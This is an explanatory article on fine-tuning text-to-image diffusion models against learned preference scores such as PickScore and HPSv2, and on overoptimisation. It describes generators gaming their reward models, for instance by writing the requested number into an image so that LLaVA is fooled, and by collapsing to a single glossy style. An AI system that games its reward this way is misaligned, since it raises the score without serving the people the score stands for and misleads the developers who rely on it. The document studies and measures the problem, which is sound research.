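# Divergence between learned reward scores and human preferences when diffusion models are fine-tuned

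## How an image generator is fine-tuned on a learned preference score

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. Developers first train a base model on a very large collection of captioned images. Many then fine-tune it, training it more briefly so that people will like its pictures better. Asking people about every picture during fine-tuning would be slow and expensive, so developers use a second network, the reward model, instead. It takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a score meant to predict human preference. Fine-tuning adjusts the generator to raise this score.

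The score is only a prediction of human preference, and training can lead the generator to produce images for which that prediction is wrong. The score may then keep rising after the images have stopped improving. Since 2023, researchers have found ways to raise the score much faster, but it is unclear whether a faster method uses its data better or departs from human preference sooner.

### From noise to image

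A diffusion model learns to remove noise that has been added to real images. In the notation of *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol et al., 2023), each training step draws random noise $\epsilon$ and mixes it with an image $x_0$ to produce $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where a larger $t$ means more noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ predicts the noise from $x_t$, the prompt $c$ and $t$, and its loss is the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2$. To generate an image, the sampler starts with pure noise $x_T$ and repeatedly removes some of the noise the network predicts until a clean image remains. Clark et al. used 50 such steps with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model that works on a compressed representation of the image and decodes it into pixels at the end.

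The early denoising steps mostly determine what is in the picture, and the late steps mostly determine its fine detail. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* by switching off the fine-tuned weights for ten steps at a time and looking at what changed.

The model receives the prompt as an extra input at every step. Most samplers also strengthen the prompt's influence through classifier-free guidance, which computes the noise estimate with and without the prompt and pushes the result further in the direction of the difference. A single prompt still gives many different images because each run starts from different noise.

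Most recent generators use flow matching, in which the noisy image lies on a straight line between the clean image and the noise, and the network predicts the direction along that line. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats diffusion and flow matching as near equivalents, since both move the current state by the network's output times a step size. One difference that matters for fine-tuning is that the usual flow-matching sampler adds no noise during sampling, so the prompt and the starting noise completely determine the image.

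This training teaches a base model to imitate its data, whether or not people like the resulting images. Prabhudesai and colleagues point out that web photographs include odd viewpoints and objects cut off at the border, whereas users mostly want a well-centred subject.

### Fitting a network to human choices

Most reward models are trained on people's choices between two images generated from the same prompt. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected such choices for *Pick-a-Pic* through a web application. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and clicked the better one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one.

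To turn choices into scores, researchers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and which *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) treats as the standard for reward models that handle images and text. If the network gives two images the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person picks the first is

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

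Suppose two pictures of a lighthouse score 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives the first picture a 73% chance of winning. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the first picture and 1.31 if the rater chose the second. The second case produces a much larger update, which moves the two scores closer together.

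This formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, so the scale has no natural zero. Because raters compare images for the same prompt, their votes also don't show whether a lighthouse image that scores 1.5 is better than a portrait that scores 1.5. The votes constrain the score only on images like those the raters saw, and the fine-tuned generator may produce different ones.

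The oldest scorer still in wide use was trained on ratings of single images rather than on comparisons. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, took images that people had rated from 1 to 10 and fitted a linear model that predicts the rating from the image's CLIP embedding. (CLIP is a network from OpenAI that maps images and texts into one vector space, where an image lies near a caption that fits it.) The model doesn't take the prompt as input, so a good picture of a dog gets the same score whether the user asked for a dog or a teapot. It was first used to filter web images, and the developers of Stable Diffusion V1 trained on the subset with predicted scores of 5 or more. Stable Diffusion V1 had therefore already learned from images selected with a score that researchers later used as a reward.

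For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked trained annotators to rank four to nine images per prompt, then split each ranking into pairs. Their model uses BLIP to combine image and text features through cross-attention, and a small final network produces the score. The model overfitted quickly, so they froze part of it to improve its predictions. PickScore, which Kirstain and colleagues fitted to their own data, is a simpler model. It is a fine-tuned version of CLIP whose score is the inner product of the prompt's vector and the image's vector, multiplied by a learned constant. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often picks a more attractive image than ordinary CLIP does, sometimes one that follows the prompt less closely.

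HPSv2, introduced in *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), has the same design. Its data came from 57 contractors without special training in art, who ranked images from several generators alongside real photographs. Wu and colleagues multiply the inner product by 100, and the generators they tested in 2023 averaged between about 23 and 28. Other papers leave out the factor, so they report 28 as 0.28. On either scale, a small numerical difference can separate a weak generator from a strong one. These three models agree with human choices roughly two thirds to five sixths of the time on their own test sets.

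Newer reward models start from vision-language models, which are large language models that also take images as input. UnifiedReward, from *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025), outputs text that either rates one image or states which of two images is better. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, kept the Bradley–Terry approach but had the network output a mean and a spread for each image, so that it could represent uncertainty about the score. For most of their data, they asked 9 to 19 annotators to compare each pair and trained only on pairs with strong agreement. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, used the largest collection of votes, which came from Arena, a public website where users compare the outputs of competing models.

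| Reward model | Judgements used in training | Network | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor V2 (2022) | Ratings of single images: 176,000 for generated images, plus 250,000 photographs and 15,000 logos | Linear layer on CLIP image embeddings | Rating, blind to the prompt |
| ImageReward (2023) | 136,892 pairs over 8,878 prompts | BLIP with a small final network | One number |
| PickScore (2023) | 583,747 choices by 4,375 users | CLIP-H | One number |
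| HPSv2 (2023) | 798,090 choices over about 434,000 images | CLIP ViT-H/14 | One number |
| UnifiedReward (2025) | About 236,000 examples, images and video | Fine-tuned vision-language model | Text |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 1.17 million pairs | Qwen2-VL with a small final network | Mean and spread |
| Arena reward model (2026) | About 5 million votes on images from over 100 generators | Qwen3.6-27B with a linear layer | One number |

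### What fine-tuning maximises

With a reward model $r$ in hand, the aim of fine-tuning fits on one line. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes it as maximising expected reward while holding the generator near a reference model, normally the base model. The common form is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\; x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[\,r(x, c)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

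The first term is the average score of the generator's images over the training prompts. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of images has moved from the base model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. Practical versions sum the penalty over the denoising steps.

Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the penalty and leaves only the first term, which does not reward variety. For each prompt, the optimal generator would then produce the single highest-scoring image every time. Actual training stops well short of that optimum but moves the generator toward it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, keep the penalty and credit it with preventing loss of quality and diversity. Xue and colleagues omit it by default because they saw little difference in performance without it.

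### Policy gradient: learning from the score alone

Policy gradient methods come from reinforcement learning. They make high-scoring outputs more probable, which requires knowing how probable an output was, and for a whole diffusion image that calculation is intractable. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, got round the problem by working with single steps. Their method, DDPO, uses a sampler that adds a little fresh noise each time. Every denoising step is then a draw from a Gaussian distribution whose mean comes from the network and whose spread is fixed, and the probability of such a draw is easy to compute. A round of training goes like this:

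1. The generator makes a batch of images, and the program stores all the intermediate states from $x_T$ to $x_0$.
2. The reward model scores each finished image.
3. For every stored step, the program computes the gradient of that step's log-probability and multiplies it by the score of the finished image.
4. The generator's weights move along the average of these products,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\Big].$$

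For a Gaussian step, the update shifts the network's prediction towards the points that were randomly sampled on the way to an image if that image scored better than average, and away from them if it scored worse. To get several updates out of one batch of images, DDPO weights each step by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It clips this ratio to limit how far the generator can move from the version that produced the images.

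The methods common since 2025 are refinements of this scheme known as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which was first used to train language models. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counted more than 200 papers on it by March 2026. The generator makes a group of images for each prompt, and training uses each image's score only relative to the scores of the rest of its group, so no separate network is needed to estimate the expected score.

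Flow-matching generators normally sample without randomness, which leaves the method nothing to explore, so Flow-GRPO injects noise at each step and adds a correction that keeps the overall distribution of images unchanged. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) explains that each step is then again a Gaussian with a fixed spread. Flow-GRPO also saves time by generating its training images in 10 steps, although the finished model uses 40. DanceGRPO, which appeared in the same month, starts all images for a prompt from the same noise, because separate starting noise had led to unstable training and reward hacking on video.

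These methods all credit every denoising step with the final image's score, even though one step may have ruined the composition and another sharpened the fur. Much of the work covered in the 2026 survey tries to divide the credit more accurately.

Ban and colleagues used a newer alternative, DiffusionNFT, which adds noise back to finished images and trains the network towards those that scored well within their group and away from those that scored badly. Like policy gradient methods, it needs only the images' scores, though it is not strictly a policy gradient method itself.

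### Reward backpropagation: learning from the slope of the score

A reward model such as PickScore is a neural network, so the gradient of its score with respect to every pixel can be computed. The pixels come from the last denoising step, and each step depends on the one before it and on the generator's weights. Reward backpropagation works backwards through these steps and changes the weights in the direction that raises the score. It uses information about how each pixel affects the score, whereas a policy gradient method uses only one score per image. Clark and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning discards useful information whenever the reward's gradient is available.

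The main obstacle is memory. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that passing a gradient through the whole denoising chain of Stable Diffusion would take about a terabyte of graphics memory for a single image. They reduced this to about 15 gigabytes with LoRA and gradient checkpointing. LoRA freezes the network and trains small matrices added to its layers, which means training about 800,000 parameters instead of 800 million. Gradient checkpointing stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others when needed.

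The methods differ mainly in how much of the chain the gradient travels through. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues published together with ImageReward, uses very little of it:

1. The sampler starts from noise and runs, without tracking gradients, to a random point among the last ten of 40 steps.
2. It takes one more step with gradients on, and jumps from there straight to a prediction of the finished image.
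3. The reward model scores that prediction, and the gradient passes back through the one tracked step into the weights.

ReFL picks the random point late in the denoising process because predictions made up to about step 15 all score low, and scores differ clearly between good and bad images only after about step 30. ReFL also keeps training on ordinary captioned images between reward updates to slow overfitting to the reward.

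DRaFT, from Clark and colleagues, runs the sampler to the end and scores the finished image. Its basic form sends the gradient back through all 50 steps, which can make the gradient grow uncontrollably. DRaFT-K sends it back through only the last $K$ steps, and $K = 1$ used computation most efficiently. DRaFT-LV adds fresh noise to the finished image a few times, repeats the last step each time, and combines the gradients, which makes the estimate steadier for roughly 10% more computation. Xu and colleagues had reported that training on the last step alone was very unstable. Differences in reward models and training set-ups may explain the conflicting results.

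AlignProp, from Prabhudesai and colleagues, runs the reward gradient back through more of the denoising steps. When the gradient ran through every step, their generator produced the same image for every prompt within two passes over the training data, an extreme case of diversity collapse. They avoided this by drawing the number of steps the gradient runs through at random between 0 and 50 for each update, so that training still had some influence on the early steps, which set the image's content.

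Policy gradient methods need only a numerical reward. Black and colleagues used the size of the compressed image file, and a count of detected objects or a rating given as text would also work. Reward backpropagation needs a score that is differentiable with respect to the image's pixels, and enough memory to hold both the reward model and the generator. It can't use a rating given as text, because gradients can't pass through the text. Reward backpropagation usually has better sample efficiency, meaning that it reaches a higher score per image scored, but a faster rise in score doesn't show that the images are better.

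### Proxy reward, gap and overoptimisation

The proxy reward is the reward model's score when training uses it in place of human preference. Validation reward is the same score on prompts that were not used in training. For example, *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots HPSv3 on the training images and, every five updates, on 64 fixed validation prompts. A rising validation curve shows that the gain carries over to new prompts, but not that people agree with the score, because the same reward model scores the images. Cross-reward evaluation, which scores the images with a different reward model, is a somewhat more independent check.

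The gap is the part of the gain in proxy reward that has no matching gain in human preference. One way to put the two on a common scale is to use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert a lead in score into a predicted win rate, then compare that with the win rate from human raters. This works only if the scores are on the scale the formula was fitted on, and published scores are often rescaled. The invented numbers below compare three checkpoints of one training run with the base model.

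| Checkpoint | Lead in proxy reward | Win rate the lead predicts | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 73% | 65% |
| Middle | 2 | 88% | 70% |
| Late | 3 | 95% | 60% |

Between the early and middle checkpoints, the gap grows from 8 points to 18, but people also like the images better. Stopping at the early checkpoint because the gap was widening would have meant missing that improvement. Between the middle and late checkpoints, human preference falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. This is overoptimisation, which means training past the point where more proxy reward comes with lower human preference. People still choose the late checkpoint over the base model 60% of the time, so an overoptimised generator is not necessarily worse than its base model.

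These cases require different evidence. One round of human judgements on one checkpoint can reveal a gap between the learned score and human preference. Detecting a fall in human preference requires judgements of at least two checkpoints from the same run, made by people or by a trustworthy substitute. Human choices between single images can also miss diversity collapse, because a rater who sees one good image can't tell that the generator now produces only images like it.

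Many papers loosely call all of this reward hacking. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) first use the term for rewards that rise without real improvement (a gap) and later define it as a decline in the true objective (overoptimisation). Ban and colleagues saw both, in that order, when they trained FLUX.2-dev, a recent open generator, directly on PickScore or on their own Arena reward model. The reward kept climbing while image quality levelled off and then got worse.

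## What overoptimised images look like

Researchers first noticed overoptimisation by looking at the images. They save copies of the generator during fine-tuning, make pictures from the same prompt and starting noise with each copy, and compare the results. Some failures are obvious without any measure of preference, such as a picture of a fox turning into static. It is harder to judge by eye whether a change like a photograph turning into a painting is a failure, because some users would prefer the painting.

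### Noise, lettering and cartoons

In 2023 Black and colleagues reported that DDPO eventually destroyed all meaningful image content on every objective they tried. Their clearest examples used file size as the reward. All images had the same resolution, so file size depended only on how well each image compressed as a JPEG. When they rewarded large files, the generator first added sharp edges and fine noise to its animals, then lost the animals and produced only noise. When they rewarded small files, it removed backgrounds and smoothed what was left, and with more training that content disappeared too. These runs show how far a generator can drift when it is optimised only for reward, but they provide little evidence about how a preference model goes wrong, because file size was never meant to predict preference.

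Black and colleagues found a different failure with a reward built on a learned model. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each image, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt in meaning. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator began to write the number into the picture. One image has eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA took the lettering as the requested number, so the image scored well although the count was wrong. Using text in an image to mislead a vision model is called a typographic attack. Black and colleagues trained the generator with DDPO, which uses no gradient from the reward model, so overoptimisation is not limited to the faster, gradient-based methods.

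The LLaVA reward also had a milder side effect. During training on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", the images followed the prompts much more faithfully, but nearly all of them became cartoon-like or artistic, although the prompts didn't ask for that style. Black and colleagues suggest that the base model may have learned from pictures in which animals doing human things are usually cartoons, or that simple cartoons may be easier for LLaVA to recognise. In the first case the style is a by-product of following the prompt, and in the second the generator is partly exploiting the scorer, but the images would look the same in both cases.

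Researchers have since reported other unrequested changes, including added human figures, a drift towards anime and oversaturated colours. Hong and colleagues found high-scoring images with unrealistic artifacts in every setting they tested.

### One picture for every prompt

Clark and colleagues saw diversity collapse when they trained on the LAION aesthetic score with the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The images improved at first, but later the generator produced very similar high-scoring images across the prompts. The aesthetic predictor scores images without using the prompt, so the same image can get the highest score for all 45.

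Reward models that do take the prompt as input led to a subtler failure. Clark and colleagues trained another generator on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. It drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly almost every time, compared with less than half the time for the base model. But it also drew detailed pictures when the prompt called for a simple drawing. The raters behind these scores had presumably liked detail in most images, and the generator added it regardless of the prompt. A developer who tested only prompts that suit a detailed picture would have seen the images improve and missed this failure.

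Clark and colleagues tried two ways to stop the collapse under the aesthetic score, and neither worked. The first was to apply dropout to the aesthetic classifier, which sets a random share of its internal values to zero on each pass so that fine-tuning can't depend on any one feature for long. The generator collapsed even with a dropout rate of 0.95. One likely reason is that dropout adds noise to the score but doesn't much change which image scores best on average.

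The second attempted fix added a term to the reward for differences between the images in a training batch. Comparing every pair would have taken too much computation, so the researchers reversed the order of the batch and compared each image with the one now in its place. In a batch of four, the size they used for small experiments, this covers two of the six possible pairs. They measured difference with either Euclidean distance or LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people. Neither gave satisfactory results. A large weight on the LPIPS term made the batches more varied, but it lowered the aesthetic score and produced overly stylised images. The term rewards any visible difference, and exaggerating the style may be an easier way to create one than drawing the right animal.

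### What examples can establish

One image is enough to prove that a failure can happen, and it often reveals the cause. A developer can see from the turtle image that LLaVA is reading text, which no reward curve could have shown. The image doesn't show how many others had lettering, and Black and colleagues, who published it as an example of the problem, gave no count.

Choosing which samples to show can also make a method look better than it is. For the sample images in their paper, Black and colleagues hand-picked the last checkpoint before each generator began to deteriorate. Those samples show each method at its best, so a reader can't tell from them how long it kept producing good images. To date the decline, they used a separate measure, the LAION aesthetic score. When they trained on ImageReward, this score fell within 25,000 scored images for the prompt "four wolves in the park",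 while samples taken at 20,000 still looked good to them.

Clark and colleagues printed uncurated samples from two generators, one trained on HPSv2 and the other on PickScore. They describe both generators as overfitted, with less variety and less photorealism. Because nobody selected the images, they are better evidence of typical output than a few striking failures, though they still come from one point in training.

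Another remedy is to print the number of passing images beside the pictures. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* shows four sample images per prompt and the number of passes among 32 for generators trained on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether an image contains what the prompt asked for. For "a purple bear", the base model produced a purple toy, which the detector classed as a teddy bear and rejected. A generator trained without the KL penalty produced bears that the detector accepted, but always in the same pale style. The count reflects the improvement but not the loss of variety, which is visible only in the pictures.

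### Measuring the loss of variety

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, tried to put numbers on that loss. They use "preference mode collapse" for the case in which a generator settles on a narrow range of high-scoring images, even if each image looks good by itself. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, with 800 for each of four kinds of variety:

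- Faces. The prompts ask for portraits that differ in age, ethnicity, gender and features such as arched eyebrows. A face-recognition network turns each face into a vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of faces. Lower is more varied.
- Styles. The prompts name one of 27 styles from the WikiArt collection. For each generated image, a program finds the real painting closest to it in style. From the number of different paintings found this way, it estimates what share of the collection an unlimited supply of images would reach, and divides this by the share that other real paintings reach.
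- Layouts. The prompts ask for two to five objects of one kind. A detector draws boxes around the objects, and a program matches the boxes between two images of the same prompt and measures how much they overlap. The score is one minus the average overlap.
- Tones. The prompts ask for a certain brightness, contrast or saturation. The score adds up the standard deviations of these three quantities over all the images.

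The layout score compares images of a single prompt, so it measures how much the starting noise still matters. The other three scores combine images from prompts that asked for different things, so they show less variety when the generator ignores those requests. However, they don't measure whether each image matches its prompt. A generator that made dark pictures for "bright" and bright ones for "dark" would still get a good tone score.

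Chen and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, an open flow-matching generator from 2024, on HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2. The table compares their method, D²-Align, with two GRPO methods, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, and with SRPO, which uses reward backpropagation. The last row is DanceGRPO with the corrected reward from D²-Align.

| Generator | Training steps | HPSv2.1 score | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tone variety |
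|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (base model) | 0 | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 300 | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 300 | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 20 | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 20 | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO, corrected reward | 300 | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

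The two generators with the highest proxy reward have the least variety on all four measures. Flow-GRPO lost about three quarters of the base model's style coverage and more than half of its tonal range. In the sample images, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO produced nearly the same face for people of different ages and ethnicities, and did not follow prompts for "low key" or black-and-white pictures. One prompt in the supplement to the 2026 conference version was for a very dark picture of a room with a shelf. The base model left out the shelf, and the two GRPO generators made the room too bright.

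Twenty people also compared the five generators on 80 sets of images and chose the one that best showed the variety requested in the prompts. For tone, they chose the base model 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. This supports the automatic scores, because the evaluators could see whether a picture had the requested tone. However, they were judging variety, and someone who wants a single attractive portrait may not care if other users get the same face.

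GRPO training may not always reduce variety this much. Chen and colleagues took their Flow-GRPO settings from a stable PickScore run, and settings tuned for HPSv2.1 might have done better. When the reward also included CLIP's measure of how well an image fits its prompt, Flow-GRPO's style coverage rose from 0.044 to 0.133 and its tone score from 0.168 to 0.316, though both stayed below the base model's scores.

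Other groups have found the same narrowing. *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes images with similar faces and camera angles late in GRPO training. Its method gave a bonus to images that differed from others made for the same prompt and constrained the early denoising steps more tightly, which raised variety by 13% to 18% at equal quality scores. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) reports variety gains of 4% to 81% with images that matched the task equally well. If a generator can reach the same score with more variety, at least part of the lost variety comes from the training method and was not needed to reach that score.

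Some of the narrowing might be harmless, since a generator that stops making bad images will also make fewer kinds of image. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* argues that the same process causes both changes. GRPO training steers nearby starting noises towards the images that scored well, and the images those noises used to produce are lost. Variety among images for the same prompt should therefore fall wherever the success rate rises. The argument doesn't depend on a flaw in the reward, so it applies to GenEval correctness as much as to a learned preference score.

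### Correcting the reward's direction

Chen and colleagues blame the collapse on fixed biases in the reward model. HPSv2.1 gives high scores to smooth, glossy images even when the prompt asks for something else. They noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered a glossy image's score, bringing it closer to the score a person would give. D²-Align replaces the added word with a learned vector $b$.

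HPSv2.1 scores an image by the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the prompt's vector $e$. D²-Align shifts the prompt's vector both ways along $b$, rescales the results to unit length to get $e_+$ and $e_-$, and scores the image against

$$\tilde e = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-), \qquad \omega = 1.5.$$

Without the rescaling, this would equal $e + 2b$. The corrected score is then roughly the old score plus a bonus that depends on the image but not on the prompt.

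The first stage of training keeps the generator frozen and trains $b$ for 3,000 steps to raise the corrected score of the generator's own images. The second stage keeps $b$ fixed and trains the generator on the corrected score for 20 steps. Since the first stage fits $b$ to images from the base model, the bonus may work partly by rewarding resemblance to that model. The learned vector gave better results than hand-picked words such as "realistic".

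D²-Align has more variety than the base model on all four measures and a higher HPSv2.1 score. But its generator trained for 20 steps and the GRPO generators for 300, and they ended at different rewards, so the table doesn't show whether D²-Align keeps more variety than GRPO at equal reward. SRPO also kept most of its variety after 20 steps, but its HPSv2.1 score ended below the base model's, so its result doesn't show whether it would keep that variety if the proxy reward rose.

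The last row of the table is a fairer test of the correction, because Chen and colleagues replaced only the reward and left DanceGRPO's training unchanged. Variety returned to the base model's level or above, and clearly exceeded it in style, layout and tone. Smaller changes to the generator can't fully explain this result, although they could explain why the gain in HPSv2.1 score shrank from 0.051 to 0.009. A generator that had barely changed would match the base model's variety, not exceed it.

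## Why a rising score can stop tracking preference

D²-Align treats the flaw in HPSv2.1 as a fixed bias that one learned vector can correct. Theoretical work describes the proxy reward more generally, as human preference plus an error of any kind. Training can raise the reward by increasing either preference or error. Whether preference keeps rising with the reward depends on how large the errors can get and which images have them.

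### Preference plus error

For an image $x$ and a prompt $c$, write

$$r(x,c) = v(x,c) + e(x,c),$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward, $v$ is how much people like the image (on the same scale) and $e$ is the reward model's error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, splits the reward in the same way. Nobody observes $v$ during training, so the generator learns only from the sum.

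When fine-tuning includes a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, a formula gives the best possible result. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, proved that for a diffusion model it is the base model's distribution, tilted towards high scores:

$$p^*(x \mid c) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,c)/\beta\big).$$

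With $\beta = 1$, an image that scores 1 point more than another becomes about 2.7 times as likely, relative to the other, as it was before fine-tuning. Real training only approximates this tilted distribution. According to *Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance* (2025), a diffusion model can reach it exactly only if training also adjusts the distribution of the starting noise, or if the sampler uses a special noise schedule.

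In the simplest case, $v$ and $e$ are independent across the base model's images, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Tilting by $\exp(r)$ is the same as tilting by $\exp(v)$ and by $\exp(e)$ separately. Each tilt raises the mean of its normal distribution by 1 and leaves its variance unchanged. Average preference and average error therefore each rise by 1, and the average proxy reward rises by 2. Each shift contributes a KL divergence of ½, so the total is 1.

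A weaker penalty allows a stronger tilt. Tilting by $\exp(\lambda r)$ raises preference by $\lambda$ and the proxy by $2\lambda$, at a KL of $\lambda^2$. At a KL of 4, preference is up by 2 and the proxy by 4. The gap between them is 2, double what it was at a KL of 1, but in this model people still like the images more as the tilt gets stronger.

If the two variances differ, preference gets the share $\mathrm{Var}(v)/(\mathrm{Var}(v)+\mathrm{Var}(e))$ of the proxy's gain. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive this from the fact that, among images with the same score, average preference is that share of the score. The result holds for the tilt and for any other method that changes how often each image appears based only on its score. In this model, two such methods that reach the same proxy reward therefore have the same gap, even if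 one reaches it ten times faster.

### Errors that make preference fall

If the reward model's errors are independent of the image, favouring high scores cannot push average preference below the base model's level, because images that people like more always have a better chance of scoring high. Average preference can fall below that level only if the error depends on the image in a way that favours images people like less.

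A rising score can easily stop tracking preference when the generator moves away from the images the reward model was trained on. Suppose that $s$ measures the amount of detail in an image and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for the base model. The reward model learned from similar images that more detail is better, so its score is $s$. People's preference is $s - s^2/4$, because they dislike too much detail. The two nearly agree around $s = 0$, where most of the rated images lie. Tilting the base distribution by $\exp(\lambda s)$ moves the average of $s$ to $\lambda$ at a KL of $\lambda^2/2$, and changes average preference by $\lambda - \lambda^2/4$. The gain in preference peaks at a KL of 2, returns to zero at a KL of 8 and is negative beyond that, while the score rises throughout.

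Gao and colleagues call this kind of failure extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Keeping the fine-tuned model close to the base model doesn't fully prevent it. Uehara and colleagues point out that the base model can make many images unlike any the raters judged, and the reward model may be wrong about those.

*ReDiF* (2025) describes a related failure in a generator trained to imitate a slower one. The reward compared the two generators' images using features from several image encoders, so it couldn't detect changes that those features didn't capture. The reward kept rising or stayed at its maximum after the images had stopped improving, and longer training added structured artifacts that the reward didn't penalise.

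Average preference can fall as the score rises, even if the error averages zero at every level of preference. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which preference $v$ is again normal with variance 1. Images with $v$ between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other images have no error. Keeping only the images that score at least 1 gives an average preference of 0.74. Raising the threshold to 4 lowers the average to 0.32, because almost every image that scores this high has $v$ between −1 and 1 and a large positive error.

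Another possible cause is a heavy-tailed error, meaning that the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. Suppose this chance is $1/t^3$, so that one image in a billion has an error above 1,000. A generator that makes such an image once in every thousand, and otherwise works like the base model, raises its average proxy reward by about 1.5 at a KL of only 0.013. The other 999 images are no better than before. With a normal error of variance 1, producing errors above 1,000 that often would take a KL of about 500.

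Kwa and colleagues proved that when the error in a reward score is independent of preference and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually returns average preference to its base level. If the error is independent but light-tailed, preference can instead rise without limit. They examined two reward models for language and found mostly light-tailed scores. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, so they attribute the falls that Gao and colleagues measured to dependence between error and preference. Dependence is also the more likely explanation for images scored with HPSv2.1, because its scores are cosine similarities, which have a maximum, so a few enormous scores can't dominate the average.

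### The laws of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in language models. Fitting a curve to human judgements would have required very many labels, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

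They tested reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold reward followed

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each method. For best-of-$n$, the KL is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, a KL of about 6, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, a KL of about 10.

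For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$ in the reinforcement-learning law, the slope of the curve is $0.5 - 0.5\log d$, which reaches zero at $d = e$, or a KL of about 7.4. The gain peaks there at 1.36 and falls back to zero when $\log d = 2$, at a KL of about 54.6. Beyond that point, the model is worse than it was before training. The table compares this curve with the Gaussian case.

| KL divergence | Proxy gain, Gaussian case | Preference gain, Gaussian case | Gold-reward gain, law with $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ |
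|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 1.23 |
| 54.6 | 14.8 | 7.4 | 0 |

The curve is quite flat around its peak. Stopping at a KL of 4 or 16 instead of 7.4 loses less than a tenth of the maximum gain, so a developer doesn't need to find the peak exactly. The formula probably fails very close to the start, where it gives an infinite slope.

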